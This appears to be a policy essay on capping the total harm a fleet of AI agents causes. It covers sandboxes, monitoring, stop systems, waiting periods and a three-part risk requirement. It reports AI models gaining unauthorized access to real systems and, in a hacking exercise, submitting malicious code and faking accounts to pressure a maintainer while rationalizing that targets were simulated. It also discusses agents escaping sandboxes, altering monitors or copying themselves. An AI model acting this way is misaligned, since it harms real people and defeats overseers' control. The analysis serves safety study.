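OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides safeguards into three stages. During research, the company contains models in sandboxes. When staff begin to use a model, the company monitors it closely and tests its alignment, meaning whether it reliably acts as intended. On release, the company adds protection against misuse and misalignment on a large scale. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the monitoring now covers most uses and every internal use that involves tools, after a July incident showed that sandboxes alone could not contain the most capable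 models. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline training environments whose boundaries the company attacked with its own strongest models.

Other rules apply once something has gone wrong. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the system itself fails. The 35 seconds don't include the time it takes to notice the problem. Suppose an agent outside its sandbox takes one action per second, each with a 0.1% risk of irreversible harm. The total risk reaches 3.4% in 35 seconds, and 97% if nobody notices for an hour.

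The table sorts these rules and two related proposals by what they limit.

| Rule | What it requires | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Safeguards before release, or during development | Entry |
| Offline training | No live internet connection | Entry |
| Safety documentation | A written safety argument before a training run continues | Entry |
| Waiting period | A fixed time for testing before staff may use a model | Entry |
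| Monitoring of whole sequences | A pause when a session looks dangerous | Risk once inside |
| Central stop system | A halt within 35 seconds of a decision | Risk once inside |

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company treats full safety cases, the structured arguments that nuclear and aviation engineers write, as a distant goal because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a waiting period for each model version. A developer would file a fingerprint of the version with an auditor and could use it only for safety testing until the period had passed. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90.

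A developer can also rule out entry into a high-risk state for a time. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November 2026 so that safety measures could keep up.

None of these rules caps the number of harms that all copies of a model may cause together. The closest any comes is OpenAI's definition of systemic risk. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, a risk is systemic if a model could foreseeably kill more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property in a single incident. The definition sets a minimum size for the harm but no limit on its probability. A million separate incidents that each cost $2,000 would do $2 billion of damage without meeting it.

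### One in a million, a hundred million times

Suppose an agent causes serious harm once in a million tasks. For one user, this risk is small, and no guardrail with a threshold of 1% or even 0.01% would ever reject a task because of it. If all the copies of the agent carry out 100 million tasks, however, the expected number of harms is

0.000001 × 100,000,000 = 100.

To bring the expected number of harms down to one, the risk per task has to be one in a hundred million. To keep the chance of any harm at 1%, it has to be about one in ten billion. A developer who tests the original agent on a million tasks before release has a 37% chance of seeing no harm. Demonstrating a risk of one in ten billion with 95% confidence would take about 30 billion harmless tasks, 300 times as many as the agent will perform.

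The expected number is 100 whether or not the harms are independent, but the consequences can be very different. If the harms are independent, their number will almost certainly be close to 100. But all copies of a model share the same weights and therefore the same flaws. In the extreme case, there might be a one-in-a-million chance that a shared flaw makes every copy fail at once, causing 100 million harms, and otherwise no harm would occur. An overseer who caps only the expected number treats the two cases alike. One who caps only the chance of any harm prefers the second, which is absurd if society could recover from 100 separate accidents but not from a simultaneous failure. An overseer of a fleet of agents therefore needs two numbers, the expected count of ordinary harms and the probability of a catastrophe.

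Developers can already measure part of such a total. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. The evaluators had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for more such cases. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

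Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, but in most of those transcripts the model had little opportunity to do this kind of harm. The company's first search covered only about 141,000 transcripts, all from security tests in which the model might have had internet access. It found three of the four incidents, or about one in 47,000 transcripts, roughly 2,500 times the overall rate. Overseers can use the overall rate to count harms across the fleet and the rate in these tests to identify which situation to keep agents out of.

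Counts like these also depend on how complete the search is. The first search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, including the fourth incident, which happened in January but was not discovered until August.

### Who estimates the risk

The agent is the obvious candidate because it knows more than anyone about what it is doing, but a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, shows what can go wrong. In July 2026, AISI asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network in a hacking exercise. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept it. The attack caused no real-world harm.

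In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation and questioned the model about it. During the exercise, the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

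A ceiling on conditional risk would have failed here if it relied on the agent's reasoning during the task. Once the model concluded that the targets were imaginary, it would have estimated the risk as zero, and any ceiling would have permitted the attack. Nothing suggests that the model reached this conclusion to satisfy a ceiling, but a ceiling would give an agent an additional incentive to reach it, just as the agent with the possibly defective machine has an incentive to skip the test. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such invalid justifications could also make monitoring harder, because a monitor may accept them.

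The same result suggests that a separate estimator might help, because the model often gave the right answer when asked directly. An overseer could put that question to another copy, which has no task to complete, and let its answer block the action. The copies share the same blind spots, so this would not catch everything, but it would at least stop an agent from acting against the answer the model gives when asked directly.

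Developers and evaluators also make mistakes. Anthropic acknowledges that its auditing before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. In the July test, the overseers themselves put the agent into a high-risk state: the institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that normally restrict hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in nine of the 43 runs. In the four earlier incidents, neither the model nor its developer knew there was an internet connection. An estimate of the probability of harm based on anyone's beliefs would have been far too low, but a simple technical check of the connection would have revealed the danger.

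### A combined requirement

Overseers can measure a total best for common harms and large numbers of tasks. They can check certain dangerous situations directly, such as an open internet connection, without estimating any probability of harm. A requirement that uses each limit where it works best would have three parts:

- Across all copies of a model and over a stated period, the developer keeps the expected number of serious harms, and the probability of a catastrophe, below stated levels.
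- The developer keeps the probability that an agent enters a state where overseers cannot see or stop it below a ceiling, judged from the facts and not from the agent's beliefs.
- The developer inspects for such states before and during each run. If an agent is in one anyway, the developer and the agent must choose whatever continuation has the lowest remaining risk.

Like the FAA's rule for latent failures, this approach limits the average risk, the chance of entering a dangerous state, and the risk once the agent is in one. The list of dangerous states would include those that the argument from oversight is about, in which an agent is outside its sandbox, can alter its own monitor or logs, or has copied itself to a machine its developer doesn't control.

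The earlier formula for the total probability of harm, p × m + d, shows what each part contributes. Suppose one task in a million leads to a loss of oversight, a quick response keeps the risk of harm in those cases to 1%, and one task in a hundred million causes sudden harm without any loss of oversight.

| Assumption | Expected harms in 100 million tasks |
|---|---|
| All estimates are right | 2 |
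| Agents escape oversight ten times as often | 11 |
| Nobody responds, and the risk after an escape is 50% | 51 |
| Both of these errors together | 501 |
| Sudden harm is ten times as likely | 11 |

If the limit on entering high-risk states fails, the requirement to respond still offers protection, and vice versa. Neither helps with sudden harm, which only the limit on the total probability of harm covers.

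Limiting entry also makes the total probability of harm easier to check. With these figures, overseers would see on average one harm and about 50 losses of oversight in about 50 million tasks. If they saw 500 losses of oversight, they would know that something was wrong long before enough harms had occurred to prove it. Even someone who cares only about the total therefore has a reason to count entries into dangerous states.

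In the July test, the second part would have required the institute to restrict the connection before the first run. The institute has since stopped enabling internet access by default in its cyber tests.

### Objections to the combined requirement

Someone who accepts the case for minimizing total harm will object that the ceiling on entry can forbid the safer option, as it does with Route 2. For example, an agent might have to leave its sandbox to stop an attack on a power grid. The requirement could allow exceptions when complying is more dangerous. But an agent that can persuade itself that its victims are imaginary can also persuade itself that there is an emergency, so a person would have to grant the exception. Since there may be no time to ask in a real emergency, overseers could approve some exceptions in advance, for named systems and kinds of attack, and accept that waiting for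 permission in other cases will sometimes allow harm the agent could have prevented.

Osogami objects that no list of dangerous states will ever be complete. For example, an agent might gain influence over its overseers through persuasion, without touching its sandbox or logs. A limit on how long the agent may act alone could serve as a backstop, since it doesn't depend on anyone having foreseen the danger. But a limit short enough to help would also interrupt a lot of harmless work.

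Inspections also produce false alarms. If a monitor wrongly pauses one task in a thousand, it will interrupt about 100,000 of the 100 million tasks. If there are 100 real losses of oversight, only about one alarm in a thousand would be genuine. Users who can resume a session with a click would soon learn to do so without checking the alarm. The first version of OpenAI's monitor was deliberately conservative, and the company has been tuning it to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Sending the alarms to trained staff would help, but reviewing 100,000 alarms at ten minutes each would take nearly 17,000 hours.

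The duty to reduce risk is hard to carry out if nobody knows which continuation is safest. Stopping the agent is usually the best guess. But an agent that stops halfway through an update to a hospital's computers may leave them unusable, and an automatic halt after a failure of the stop system would do this to many customers at once. Developers would need to work out a safe way to stop for each kind of task before an agent begins it, much as a shield needs a backup controller.

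The cap on total harm could apply to each developer separately or to all of them together. If ten developers may each cause one expected harm a year, the public faces ten expected harms a year. A new developer would either add to that number or take part of the others' allowance, and a firm that released its model's weights could neither count nor stop the tasks the model performs. For ordinary harms, a regulator could set each developer's share in proportion to use. But a cap on the risk of a catastrophe that no society could recover from has to be a single total for all developers, including those outside the regulator's reach.
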